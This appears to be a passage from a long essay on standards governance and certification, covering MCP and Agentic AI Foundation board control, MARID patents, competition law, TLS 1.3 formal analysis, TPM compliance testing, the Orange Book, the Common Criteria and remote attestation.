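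Suppose each foundation had eight platinum, 15 gold and 30 silver members. Under these formulas, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's board would have 8 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 18 seats, and the PyTorch Foundation's would have 8 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 18. Platinum members would hold 44 per cent of the seats on either board, so they would need other directors' support to win a vote. At the Agentic AI Foundation they would still hold 89 per cent.

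The foundation's charter also allows no more than eight platinum members, so a ninth company cannot buy a board seat of its own. Bucknall and colleagues found no such limit at the other two. The IETF has a different kind of limit, on how many nominating committee places one company can take.

For the first three years, platinum members that contributed projects can veto changes to the charter, new policies, additional projects and any increase in the limit. Bucknall and colleagues identify Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto. Each platinum member also appoints one person to the foundation's technical committee, which has no other members.

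Maintainers, not the board, run the Model Context Protocol (MCP) day to day. Two lead maintainers hold ultimate authority for life, and only they can propose changes to the project's governance. Below them, six core maintainers make the final technical decisions. This arrangement stayed in place when Anthropic donated MCP to the foundation. One of the lead maintainers also chairs the foundation's technical committee. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Active contributors to Kubernetes, the best-known project at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms.

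A few people with a clear design in mind can keep a fast-growing protocol coherent, and may be able to make security improvements that a larger committee would delay. Anyone who dislikes their decisions can copy the code and start a rival project. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a rival could succeed, because many of the companies that might support it already support MCP. They also note that, apart from the three-year veto, nothing in the rules makes the concentration of power temporary. They worry that the maintainers could favour their employers' products, or refuse a feature that would help a competitor, and nobody else could remove them, though they do not claim that anyone has abused this power.

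The arrangement is probably enough to keep the largest AI companies involved, since they run it. It offers much less to the thousands of developers who write MCP servers and would have to do much of the work if the specification changed.

### Patents and the failure of MARID

A patent can stop a standard even after everyone has agreed on the text. Lawyers call a patent essential if nobody can follow the specification without using the patented method. The owner of an essential patent can wait until products are on sale and then demand a fee.

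The IETF deals with patents mainly through disclosure. Its rules, last revised in 2017, require participants to reveal any patent they know of that belongs to them or their employer and covers something they are proposing or discussing. The owner does not have to license it. The working group decides whether to accept the terms on offer, design around the patent or take the risk.

The W3C goes further by generally requiring companies that help write a specification to license their essential patents to everyone without charge, although they can exclude a particular patent if they say so early enough. FIDO's members promise not to enforce their essential patents against other members who implement its specifications. The Trusted Computing Group's members agree to license theirs to one another on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Under these terms, the owner can charge a fee but cannot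 refuse a licence or treat one member worse than another, though there is plenty of room to disagree about what counts as reasonable.

Even a small fee is a serious obstacle for free software, because its developers let anyone copy it and cannot count the copies. In 2004 the IETF discovered that a patent licence could cause similar trouble even without a fee.

E-mail servers at the time had no reliable way to tell whether a message came from the domain in its return address, which helped spammers and phishers. The IETF set up a working group called MARID to fix this. A bank, for example, would publish a list of the machines allowed to send its mail, using the domain name system. Any receiving server could then look up the list and reject mail sent in the bank's name from a machine that was not on it.

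The two main designs checked different addresses. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), developed by independent engineers, checked the return address that mail servers exchange before sending the message. Microsoft's design checked an address inside the message, closer to what the reader sees. The group tried to combine them in a proposal called Sender ID.

Microsoft had applied for patents that covered part of its method. It disclosed this and offered a free licence, as the IETF's rules allowed. However, developers could not pass the licence on with their software, so anyone who modified and redistributed a mail program would need their own from Microsoft. Free-software licences let every recipient change the program and pass it on without asking permission. In September 2004 the Apache Software Foundation and the Debian project, two major distributors of free software, announced that they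 could not implement Sender ID on Microsoft's terms. The patents were still pending, so nobody could be sure what they would eventually cover.

The standard needed the objectors' cooperation because free programs handled much of the internet's mail. The chairs could not find consensus, and the IETF closed the group that month, about half a year after it began. In 2006 the IETF published SPF and Sender ID separately as experiments, even though the same published list could have different meanings under the two. Microsoft promised that year not to enforce the patents, but by then many developers had lost interest in Sender ID. SPF did not join the IETF's standards track until 2014.

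The engineers also disagreed about which address a server should check, and they might not have settled that even if the licence had been acceptable. Disclosure worked as intended, because developers learned of the patents before they had built Sender ID into their products. But it could not make Microsoft offer terms they could accept. A royalty-free policy like the W3C's would have raised the question of licence terms at the start, although Microsoft might then have stayed away.

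### What competition law lets rivals agree

Companies that write a standard together are often competitors, and competition law limits what they can agree on. In the United States and the European Union, competitors generally break the law if they agree to fix prices, divide up customers or limit production. The authorities are more lenient with standards, because buyers benefit when products work together. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard is generally acceptable if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and anyone can get the necessary patent licences on fair terms. American courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition.

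In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many US states had adopted as law, considered whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel company behind the plan could be liable under competition law, even though it had followed the association's rules. Resnick's imaginary salespeople would have done much the same thing at the IETF, but the chair could have ignored them. An open process that records the reasons for decisions therefore protects participants in court and makes the standard more acceptable.

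A standard can also harm competition even when its members have written it properly. Anderson argued in 2003 that trusted computing would tie customers more tightly to dominant software companies. If a customer would have to spend $500 to switch to a rival product, for example on retraining staff and converting files, the current supplier can charge up to about $500 more than the rival before the customer leaves. By this reasoning, the value of a software company's customer base is roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch. If the company can double that cost, the value of its customer base should double too.

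The new chip could make switching harder by helping a program encrypt its files so that only approved software could open them. Anderson gives the example of a law firm that wants to leave Microsoft Office but holds confidential documents that clients have restricted to named partners. The firm would need each client's permission to move the documents to another system. It may have thousands of clients and former clients, including some it has quarrelled with, and a few are bound to refuse. The firm would then have to keep paying for the old software as well as the new.

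Anderson also thought consortia helped large companies avoid trouble with competition authorities. He describes how Intel typically set one up to develop a technology that would make PCs more useful. The founders pooled some of their patents and published a standard. Other companies could get a licence if they gave all the members free use of any patents of their own that would block use of the standard. This increased sales of PCs, and therefore of Intel's processors, and stopped any competitor from controlling a technology that might threaten Intel. The authorities did not seem worried as long as the standard was open to everyone.

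Microsoft replied that its software for the chip would not censor data or take control of the computer from its owner. It acknowledged that a program could use the technology to enforce a policy, but said that the user and the provider would both have agreed to that policy, and that anyone could write such a program. Anderson was not persuaded. He argued that a film studio might decide to support Windows and ignore Linux, and Microsoft could truthfully say that the studio had made the decision. The maker of a rival system would then have to persuade many studios separately, whereas before it might have sued the single body that approved systems for the whole industry.

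Anderson underrates the reply in one respect, because users do sometimes want enforceable restrictions, for example on who can read their medical records. But a customer who has to accept a policy to open her own files has not meaningfully agreed to it. Anderson proposed that legislators ask whether consumers end up better or worse off. This test is sensible for a standard but hard to apply before anyone has used the product.

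### Agreements between AI developers

Competition law allows a good deal of cooperation on safety among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They can probably agree on a common test of whether a model helps with building a biological weapon, or on a format for reporting security flaws, if they publish the test or format and let others use it. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Sharing this kind of information carries little legal risk as long as the companies leave out prices, customers and release plans.

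It would be riskier for the founders to agree that nobody will release a model until it passes a certain test. This could count as a safety standard, but it would also decide which products reach the market and when. If the founders wrote a test that only they could afford to run, a smaller company could reasonably complain that they were using safety to exclude it.

An agreement to slow down development would be the hardest to defend. Competitors would be promising one another to produce less, or later, and good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering association's rule forbidding its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether they were right, because it regarded the value of competition as a question for Congress. AI developers could argue that their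 dangers are much greater and that they are not trying to raise prices, but relying on this would be risky without some assurance from the government.

A company can still decide on its own to slow down, though it may lose customers to those that don't. A government can also require every developer to meet the same safety rule, or exempt a particular agreement from competition law. Either government action would protect companies more than a consortium's own rules could, however open the consortium was.

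The second condition for success is that those who must implement a standard accept the process that produced it. They must also be able to use the necessary patents and cooperate with competitors without serious legal risk.

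## Testing the specification and certifying products

Companies can agree on a process, settle the patents and still publish a specification with a mistake in it. Manufacturers can also misread a sound specification or follow only the parts that suit them. A standards body can find mistakes in a specification by having people implement it and attack it before publication. A conformance test checks whether a product does what the specification says. Certification adds a formal statement from an authorised body that the product passed.

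### Building first or specifying first

The engineers who wrote TCP/IP had already seen an earlier protocol, NCP, fail. NCP ran ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, and assumed a single uniform network. In the early 1970s the US Defense Department's research agency began building networks that used radio and satellites, and NCP could not handle their different packet sizes, delays and faults. TCP/IP could, and ARPANET's operators permanently switched off NCP on 1 January 1983. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the IETF continued to develop specifications alongside working implementations. Engineers brought an implementation with their proposal and revised the text as they tested it. In 1992 David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, said the IETF believed in "rough consensus and running code". The IETF values running code, meaning working implementations,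 as evidence that people can build what a specification describes.

The OSI committees wanted complete specifications before anyone built anything, so they had no such evidence. A committee could settle a disagreement by including both sides' features, and nobody would learn how hard the combination was to implement until a programmer tried. OSI also had to compete with TCP/IP, which universities and research laboratories already used and which the growth of the web after 1993 made practically impossible to replace. A well-tested rival that arrived as late as OSI might have lost too.

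The IETF's formal rules require less than Clark's slogan suggests. A specification can become a Proposed Standard, the lower of the IETF's two grades, without any implementation. The higher grade requires at least two independent implementations that work together, and many widely used protocols never reach it. The implementations must be independent because one team could make the same misreading in two programs, and the programs would still work together.

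Running code is also poor evidence of security, because most attacks don't interrupt a program's normal work. TCP/IP carried traffic for years without a way to check a packet's source address. In the late 1980s Steve Bellovin, a security researcher, showed that an attacker could forge that address to impersonate a trusted computer and run commands on another.

### Attacking TLS 1.3 before publication

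The older versions of TLS had the same weakness. Browsers and servers from different companies worked together well, but between 2011 and 2015 researchers published a series of attacks, including BEAST, Lucky Thirteen and Logjam. Each time, the IETF and the browser companies had to repair a protocol that millions of servers were already using.

The IETF working group for TLS 1.3, the current protocol for encrypting web traffic, asked researchers to attack its drafts before the standard was published. The group posted draft 0 in April 2014. In February 2016, researchers and members of the group met in San Diego to discuss whether the protocol was ready. The group posted draft 28 in March 2018, and the IETF published the result as an RFC that August.

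Some of the researchers wrote proofs by hand, and others used software. A program such as Tamarin or ProVerif starts from a formal description of the protocol and assumes an attacker who can read, block, repeat and alter any message on the network but cannot break the encryption. The researcher states a property, for example that when a browser accepts a key as shared with a bank, nobody else knows that key. The program looks for any sequence of messages that would violate the property, across any number of simultaneous connections. It may find an attack, prove that none exists within the model, or run out of time or memory. Another program, CryptoVerif, also accounts for the small chance that an attacker breaks the cryptography.

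In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin to prove the main properties of draft 10. When they added a feature the working group was considering, which let a server request the client's certificate in the middle of a connection, Tamarin found an attack. The attack also relied on a feature that lets a client resume an earlier connection using a key it already shares with the server.

Suppose a customer connects to a malicious server, which connects to her bank at the same time. When both connections resume, the malicious server copies the random numbers and the name of the shared key from one to the other. The two connections use different keys, but their records now match. When the bank asks the malicious server to prove its identity, the server forwards the request to the customer, who signs the record of her own connection. Her signature also fits the bank's record, so the bank mistakes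 the malicious server for the customer. The working group fixed this by making the signature cover a message that depends on the key. FIDO's signatures cover the website's address for much the same reason.

Researchers found another kind of flaw in how a browser and a server agreed on a version. An attacker could interfere with their first messages so that they fell back to TLS 1.2, with its known weaknesses, even though both supported TLS 1.3. In the published protocol, a server that supports TLS 1.3 but receives a request for an older version puts a fixed pattern in its random number. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 recognises the pattern and ends the connection. In most connections the attacker cannot remove the pattern, because the server signs the random number.

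By 2017 Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Bruno Blanchet and Nadim Kobeissi had proved draft 18 of TLS 1.3 secure with CryptoVerif, and Cremers and colleagues had analysed draft 21 with Tamarin. The second analysis confirmed nearly all the properties the working group wanted, but it also showed that a client that proves its identity in mid-connection cannot tell whether the server has accepted the proof. The group left applications to deal with this. Because companies wanted the speed, the group also kept a feature that lets a browser send data in its first message, and warned in the RFC that an attacker can record that message and send it again.

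The proofs covered only what the researchers had modelled, and they left out a case that Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described in 2019. If two machines share a single key and each can act as client or server, an attacker can send one machine's messages back to it, and the machine will connect to itself without detecting that it hasn't reached its partner. This arrangement is unusual, operators can avoid it by giving each machine its own role, and the attack is much less serious than those on earlier versions. Companies had some trouble deploying TLS 1.3, but the four years of analysis spared them a repeat of the emergency repairs of 2011 to 2015.

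### TPMs that did not follow their specification

The TPM's designers persuaded competing manufacturers to accept a common interface, but the specification they wrote was hard to follow. Version 1.2 ran to about 800 pages in three documents. The computer scientist Sadeghi wrote in *Challenges for Trusted Computing* that it had so many commands and parameters that it "seems unmanageable". He also noted that nobody had worked out which functions a TPM needed.

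Manufacturers advertised their chips as compliant, and buyers had no practical way to check. Sadeghi and four colleagues therefore built a prototype test suite, described in *TCG inside?* (2006). According to *Towards a New Framework for TPM Compliance Testing* (Elhagari, Shanmugam and Ab. Manan, 2015), the first compliance tests sent the chip a command and compared its return code with the one the specification required, without examining the chip's internals.

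One command, for example, tells the chip to create a new key and encrypt it under an existing one. The chip must first be enabled, active and owned. These three settings give eight possible states, and in seven of them the chip should reject the command with a particular error code. In the eighth, the tester sends a correct command and expects it to succeed. The tester then sends it again with exactly one parameter changed, to a value that the specification doesn't define, that makes no sense, or that is valid elsewhere but not in this command. If the tester gives an undefined purpose for the key, the chip should report that the purpose is invalid. The tester repeats this for each parameter, then moves on to the next command.

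Chips from Infineon, Atmel and STMicroelectronics all failed some of these tests, so the problem was clearly not confined to one manufacturer. Sadeghi wrote that most TPMs on the market were non-compliant. *TCG inside?* reports only that "many" implementations broke the specification and had bugs, and its tests did not cover the whole specification, so the exact share is uncertain.

Winandy (2006), one of Sadeghi's co-authors, explained on his blog that an attacker could use wrong error codes to identify a chip's model and then choose a suitable attack, such as guessing passwords. But most of the deviations probably did more harm to software developers, who could not assume that a program that worked with one chip would work with another.

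The specification provided for conformance credentials, meant to show that a type of TPM complied with it. In a 2008 paper for the *Research Workshop on Challenges for Trusted Computing* at ETISS, a European summer school, Shane Balfe and colleagues reported that they knew of no computer on sale with such a credential. There were no conformance testing facilities, and they expected manufacturers to keep producing non-compliant chips.

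The Trusted Computing Group eventually started a certification programme. A datasheet from the chip maker Infineon describes more than 400 compliance tests, an outside laboratory's check of the chip's resistance to attack, and a public list of the products that pass. According to Electronic Specifier, Infineon was the first chip maker to complete the programme. By then manufacturers had put TPMs into many computers. There was still little independent scrutiny, even after version 2.0 replaced the old design. Svenda, Dufka and colleagues noted in *TPMScan* (2024) that nobody had systematically studied the security of these chips or how manufacturers repaired their flaws, even though the chips were widely used.

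### How FIDO certifies products

The FIDO Alliance began certifying products in 2015, a few months after publishing its first specifications, so manufacturers could test their products while the market was still small. A manufacturer first runs the alliance's test software, which sends the product both correct and deliberately faulty messages, as the TPM testers did. A server, for example, must reject a signature made for a different challenge. The manufacturer then takes the product to an interoperability event, where devices must register and sign in with other companies' servers. If two products fail to work together, their engineers can find out on the spot which one is wrong, or whether the specification allows two readings.

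These tests show that a device follows the protocol, and the alliance separately assesses how well the device guards the private key, at several levels. At Level 1 the manufacturer answers a detailed questionnaire about its design, and the alliance's security staff review the answers. At Level 2 an accredited laboratory examines whether the key stays safe if an attacker takes over the device's main operating system. Level 3 also requires protection against someone who opens the device and attacks its circuits. A company can therefore certify a cheap product without paying for the analysis that a bank or a defence ministry might want.

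The alliance also maintains the Metadata Service, a register that websites can download as a signed file. Each entry describes a device model, including its certification level and how it protects keys. If someone finds a serious flaw, the alliance can add a notice that attackers can extract keys, that an update is available or that the alliance has revoked the certificate. A website that asked for the model at registration can then refuse the device or demand another proof of identity. But many consumer websites never ask for the model, and synchronised passkeys often don't identify the device that made them. The register is mainly useful to employers, banks and governments that choose which devices to accept.

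Even a website that does ask may have no good remedy. In September 2024 Thomas Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, showed that he could copy a private key from a YubiKey 5, one of the best-known security keys. He had to open the case and record the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signed. The manufacturer, Yubico, had already replaced the faulty code in new keys, but owners cannot update the software on old ones, so they had to buy a new key or accept the risk. Most were right to keep the old key, because a thief would need the device itself and expensive equipment, while anyone who went back to passwords could be phished from anywhere.

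The flaw was in software from Infineon, which supplied the chip. Roche noted that the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations under the Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying the security of computer products.

### The Orange Book

The Common Criteria grew partly out of an American scheme that had already gone badly wrong. By the late 1960s several people could use one computer at the same time, and the US military wanted to keep secret files on machines shared with users who had no clearance to read them. An expert panel concluded that existing technology could not do this safely. After a decade of research, the Defense Department decided to set criteria for commercial products, and in August 1983 it published them in a document known as the Orange Book, after its cover.

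*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) is an account by Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led work on secure software at Microsoft. The Orange Book's criteria placed products in classes, and the important step was from C2 to B1, where mandatory access control began. Ordinary access control lets a file's owner decide who may read it. Under mandatory control, the system labels each file and keeps secret information from uncleared users, even if the owner wants to share it.

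| Class | What it added | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Basic access control | 1 |
| C2 | Tighter control and records of use | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | Search for hidden channels, severe attack testing | 6 |
| B3 | A minimal, tamper-resistant security core | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design | 4 |

These figures total 76 evaluations in 15 years, with some products evaluated more than once. The government had expected companies to start at C2 and move quickly to higher classes. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" for the classes above. But Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because too few customers wanted it, and IBM stopped selling a B2 operating system and gave it away. Commercial customers did not want mandatory control, and even the military found it awkward. In a naval experiment with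 secure e-mail, a system built on the official model was almost unusable.

The evaluations were also slow. *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, says each took two or three years. The National Security Agency (NSA) did them at public expense, and the products were out of date by the time it finished. The agency had hoped that a common standard would enlarge the market and lower prices, but few people wanted to buy outdated computers.

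Part of the delay came from arguments about what the text meant. An early draft had named real products as examples for each class, but the final version left them out. IBM's access-control product RACF had been an example for C2, yet it received only C1 in 1984, apparently because a new file could contain remnants of a deleted one. Other disputes, such as whether the rules applied to machine-room operators, had no clear answer in the text. Evaluators and companies posted more than 2,500 entries in an online forum. A 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded design documents that the lower classes did not clearly require, so companies hired people to write documents that their own programmers never used.

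In the late 1980s the government set a lower goal and required C2 for systems that handled national security information. This worked better, and most large companies had their standard operating systems evaluated. C2's basic features are common today, but Lipner doubts that this is because of the Orange Book, since companies might have added them anyway. He concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good overall, because it led researchers and companies to spend years on features that customers never used.

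### The Common Criteria

Meanwhile, European governments had set up their own scheme, in which the manufacturer chose and paid the laboratory. When European and North American governments merged their schemes into the Common Criteria in the 1990s, they adopted this arrangement for most evaluations, so manufacturers could shop around for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions or charged the least. Anderson reports that an evaluation in Germany costs perhaps three times as much as one in Hungary and is far harder to pass. In theory, a government could withdraw the licence of a laboratory that cut corners, but he writes that this never happened under the European scheme.

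The Orange Book prescribed one security policy for everyone. Under the Common Criteria, anyone can propose a protection profile, which lists the requirements for a class of product, such as smartcards or firewalls. This avoids forcing military features on civilian buyers, but it also lets companies write requirements they can easily meet. A profile for cash machines explicitly omitted a security policy. Manufacturers obtained certificates for fax machines that did not encrypt faxes. A company could also have its product's start-up code evaluated but leave out most of the operating system. Buyers could discover these gaps by reading the documents, but few do, and the certificate has the same name however weak the requirements or narrow the evaluation.

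Certification is expensive for anyone who takes it seriously. Anderson estimates that a start-up selling hardware to protect cryptographic keys would need several million euros and several years. Established companies can afford this, and some have lobbied for requirements that raise newcomers' costs. For example, smartcard manufacturers pressed laboratories to require other companies to develop products on computers cut off from the internet.

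A certificate also applies only to the version the laboratory examined, and the Criteria do not cover re-evaluation. This is a serious problem for software that needs a security update every month. The buyer can keep the certified version, with its known holes, or install the update and lose the assurance that the certificate was supposed to give. Evaluating a single version could take years. In April 2002, Atmel's consultants drafted the statement of what the evaluation of its TPM would cover, and the American scheme completed its *Atmel AT97SC3201 Trusted Computing Module (TPM) Validation Report* (2005) three years later. The report states that it is neither a government endorsement nor a warranty.

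Certification also did not reliably catch the flaws it was meant to find. *TPM-FAIL* (2019) recovered private keys from TPMs by measuring small differences in how long they took to produce signatures. One of the chips, made by STMicroelectronics, had a Common Criteria certificate that was meant to cover this kind of attack. The paper counted this as the second time the certification process had failed to provide the security it promised.

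In 2014 the American Common Criteria scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It replaced them with narrow tests of particular features. Britain left the Common Criteria in 2019.

### What this record means for AI

Baker (2025), a former general counsel of the NSA, drew on this history in an essay for Microsoft's research programme *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. He calls setting standards and testing against them the closest thing we have to an answer to computer insecurity, but "at best a partial success". He attributes many of the failures to politics and policy, and expects this history to help predict how AI standards will succeed and fail.

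His verdict is fair for the Orange Book and the Common Criteria, but it is too pessimistic about testing in general, because it does not fit TLS 1.3 or FIDO's conformance tests. Those tests checked for something precise, and engineers could repeat them at little cost whenever the specification or the product changed. Orange Book evaluators checked whether a system met a military policy that most buyers did not need. Common Criteria laboratories often examined whatever the manufacturer had chosen to submit. Politics contributed to both failures, but so did decisions about what to test and who would pay, and an AI standards body can make those decisions differently.

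There is also a good argument for keeping outside evaluation despite its record. Buyers who cannot judge security will not pay extra for it, so companies that invest in it lose sales to those that only advertise it. An imperfect test can still expose the worst products. Anderson mocks the Common Criteria at length but grants them limited success with smartcards and TPMs. He says payment rules or laws required certificates for these products, and a committee of European intelligence agencies kept the laboratories honest for a while.

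He finds a better model in the American insurance industry, which set up a joint laboratory in 1894 because it was paying for fires caused by electric lighting. Insurers lose money when a certified product fails, so they have a reason to want strict tests. German insurance laboratories have withdrawn certificates for locks as burglars' tools improved. American laboratories have been more reluctant to do so, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. No comparable group yet bears most of the cost when an AI product fails, which makes it more important that the developer not choose the laboratory.

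Speed will matter even more for AI than it did for operating systems. AI developers replace their models several times a year and change the surrounding software even more often. By the end of a three-year evaluation like Atmel's, nobody would still be using the product. Developers could run an automated test of an AI protocol on every new version, as FIDO's members can with theirs, and use a laboratory only for changes that affect how the product protects its secrets. The third condition for success is therefore a test that measures the property that matters and is cheap enough to repeat for each version.

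## Proving a machine's state to others: the TPM and remote attestation

A certificate shows that a laboratory tested one version of a product. A company whose employee connects from a laptop also needs to know whether that laptop still runs an approved, unaltered version. It can't rely on the laptop's own software to tell it, because an intruder who controls the machine can make that software report that nothing is wrong. The Trusted Computing Group's solution was for the TPM to sign its record of the software that the computer started. Engineers call it remote attestation when a machine uses a signed report like this to prove to another party what hardware or software it is running.

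### The built-in key and the registers

The manufacturer gives each TPM a unique key pair, the endorsement key, and signs a certificate for the public half. The private half never leaves the chip. Lee-Thorp (2010), in *Attestation in Trusted Computing*, explains that the chip uses the endorsement key only for decryption. The chip signs its reports with a separate attestation key.

The chip also has up to 24 registers, each large enough to hold one hash. The registers that record the start-up contain only zeros when the computer starts. No program can write a value of its choice into them. A program can only give the chip a measurement, which is the hash of a piece of software or a settings file, and the chip combines it with whatever the register already holds:

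new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is the hash function, and ‖ again joins two pieces of data end to end.

Each program in the start-up sequence, rather than the chip, measures the next program before running it. On a PC, a small piece of firmware runs first and measures the rest of the firmware, which measures the loader, which measures the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Suppose an attacker replaces the kernel. The loader measures the replacement before starting it, so the register has already changed by the time the attacker's code runs, and the code can't change it back. The attacker could also alter the loader so that it submits a false measurement, but the firmware would have measured the altered loader. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage except the first. Nothing runs before the first piece of firmware, so nothing can check it, and the whole chain depends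 on that firmware being sound. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) points out that the TPM and its supplier can't guarantee that it is. The computer's manufacturer has to protect the firmware by other means.

### A worked example

A modern hash usually has 64 hexadecimal digits, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The firmware's measurement is 12, the loader's is 35 and the kernel's is 58.

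| Start-up sequence | After the first component | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware (12), loader (35), kernel (58) | 12 | 19 | 91 |
| Firmware (12), altered loader (36), kernel (58) | 12 | 20 | 98 |
| Firmware (12), kernel (58), loader (35) | 12 | 42 | 29 |

The normal sequence ends at 91. A small change to the loader produces 98, even though the other two components are unchanged. Swapping the order of the loader and the kernel produces 29, although all three components are genuine. The short final number therefore depends on every component and on their order.

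The toy rule would be easy to cheat. The altered loader leaves the register at 20, and an attacker could bring it back to 91 by supplying a kernel with a measurement of 51. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a kernel. Version 1.2 of the TPM uses an older function, SHA-1, for which researchers have constructed different files with the same hash. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend version 2.0 partly for this reason.

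### How another party checks the report

The party that checks the report is called the verifier. In the example of the laptop, it could be a server belonging to the employer. The check has six steps:

1. The verifier sends the laptop a random challenge and a list of the registers it wants to see.
2. The TPM signs the values of those registers together with the challenge, using its attestation key.
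3. The laptop returns the signed report, a certificate for the attestation key and an event log. The log lists every measurement in order, with a note of what each one refers to.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate. It also checks that the report contains the challenge it has just sent, so an intruder can't submit an old report from before the break-in.
5. The verifier repeats the chip's calculation, starting from zero and using the measurements in the log. If it arrives at the signed values, the log is accurate.
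6. It compares each measurement with its reference values, a list of hashes of the software it is willing to accept.

The log needs no signature, because if an intruder deleted an entry or changed a digit, the fifth step would produce the wrong value.

### The number of acceptable results

A verifier could keep a list of acceptable final values instead of using the log. This works for a device that always starts the same software in the same order, but it quickly becomes impractical on an ordinary computer. If ten components start in a fixed order and the verifier accepts four versions of each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 acceptable final values. Accepting a fifth version of just one component adds 4⁹ = 262,144 more. With four versions of each component and any starting order, there would be about 3.8 trillion.

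With the event log, the verifier needs only 10 × 4 = 40 reference values, because it can check each component separately, and each new version adds just one. Using several registers also reduces the number of values needed. By convention, PCs record firmware, firmware settings and the loader in different registers, so an update to one doesn't change the value for another. If the ten components were divided equally among five registers, each register would have 4² = 16 acceptable values, for a total of 80.

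The log reduces the arithmetic, but someone still has to supply a reference value for everything on the machine. Lee-Thorp describes an experimental Linux system that measured programs as the computer loaded them, long after start-up. The log grew so quickly that the designers had the system record a program again only if it had changed. The system also had no good way to judge settings files, because it couldn't determine what a program would do with them. It had the same problem with data arriving over the network, which nobody could have measured in advance.

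The verifier must also decide what to do about software it doesn't recognise. If it accepts only programs on an approved list, it will reject a laptop for running a harmless utility that isn't listed. If it rejects only programs known to be malicious, an attacker can change a few characters in one of them, which changes its hash so that the verifier no longer recognises it.

### What attestation proves

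A valid report proves that a genuine TPM has received a particular series of measurements since the last restart. If the first piece of firmware and everything after it took these measurements correctly, the verifier can also determine which software started, but not whether that software is secure. An unmodified program with a serious security hole still has a hash that matches the manufacturer's reference value.

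Even identifying the program may not be enough. Lee-Thorp gives the example of a remote-login program started twice, once with its normal settings file and once with a malicious one. The verifier can tell from the log that both copies and both files were loaded, but not which copy it is talking to.

The report also does not show what has happened since the software started. An intruder who exploits a hole in a running program can change its instructions in memory without starting anything new, so the machine has nothing to measure. Lee-Thorp describes a demonstration of this on Linux. A verifier can ask for another report after a transaction, but that report will not show the change either. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous checking of running software from their scope and say that many researchers are still working on it.

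Physical access creates further problems. Researchers found that they could reset the TPM in some early computers without restarting the rest of the machine. This returned the TPM's registers to zero, and the researchers could then give it the measurements of a legitimate start-up while the computer ran different software.

Lee-Thorp concluded in 2010 that attestation fell short of its stated goals, mainly because it checked software only at load time and because frequent updates caused a "combinatorial explosion" of configurations. In a popular alternative, an independent evaluator certifies that a configuration has some useful property, such as keeping programs separate, so the verifier needn't recognise each component. Lee-Thorp was sceptical of this too, because evaluators had examined very little commercial software and the smallest update would invalidate their certificate.

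He thought attestation could work in closed systems, where one authority chooses the hardware and software. For open systems, he recommended writing applications so that much less code had to be trusted. Processors had already begun to support this by starting a new chain of measurements while the computer was running, so the log might contain only two entries, one for a small loader and one for the protected program. He was right about the ordinary PC, and most successful uses since then have taken one of these two approaches.

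### Whose rules the chip enforces

In these examples, the employer who checks a laptop also owns it. The most heated dispute about attestation was over cases where someone other than the owner does the checking. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, agreed that the chip could protect a user's keys from viruses. But its technologist Schoen argued in *Trusted Computing* that attestation could also protect a computer against its owner.

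Some banks at the time claimed that their websites required Microsoft's browser. Customers who preferred another browser set it to identify itself as Microsoft's, and the bank could not tell the difference. Attestation would let the bank detect the substitution. The Trusted Computing Group's members pointed out that the customer could refuse to attest, but the bank could then turn her away. Schoen feared that attestation would also shut out Samba, a free program that lets other systems share files with Windows computers. Samba's developers had worked out Microsoft's protocol for themselves, but that work would be useless if Windows accepted connections only from Microsoft's own software. Anderson's prediction that trusted computing would make it harder to leave a supplier also depended on the ability to verify what software another computer was running.

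Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, added that this could happen without any bad intentions. Proving that an unfamiliar system was as secure as a familiar one might cost millions of dollars, so a bank would examine the most popular systems first and might never examine the others. Without attestation, the developers of a less popular system could make it compatible at their own expense, but with attestation they would have to wait for approval from a bank that had little to gain by giving it.

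Schoen was commenting on the group's draft principles, which condemned coercing people into using the chip, except where coercion was "completely appropriate". The draft suggested that a bank that did not insist on attestation might soon become insolvent. Schoen replied that banks did not insist on it and were still in business.

Schoen's remedy, proposed in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, was to let an owner who was physically present make the chip sign register values of her choice in place of the real ones. A customer with an unapproved browser could then send the bank a report showing the approved one. A virus could not do this, because it could not be physically present. The bank would still find out about changes made without the owner's knowledge, and an employer would keep control of its employees' laptops because it owned them.

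The EFF conceded that an override would rule out some uses. The operator of an online game could not use attestation to catch players who had modified the game to cheat. A scientific project that borrowed volunteers' computers could not be certain that the volunteers had run its calculations honestly.

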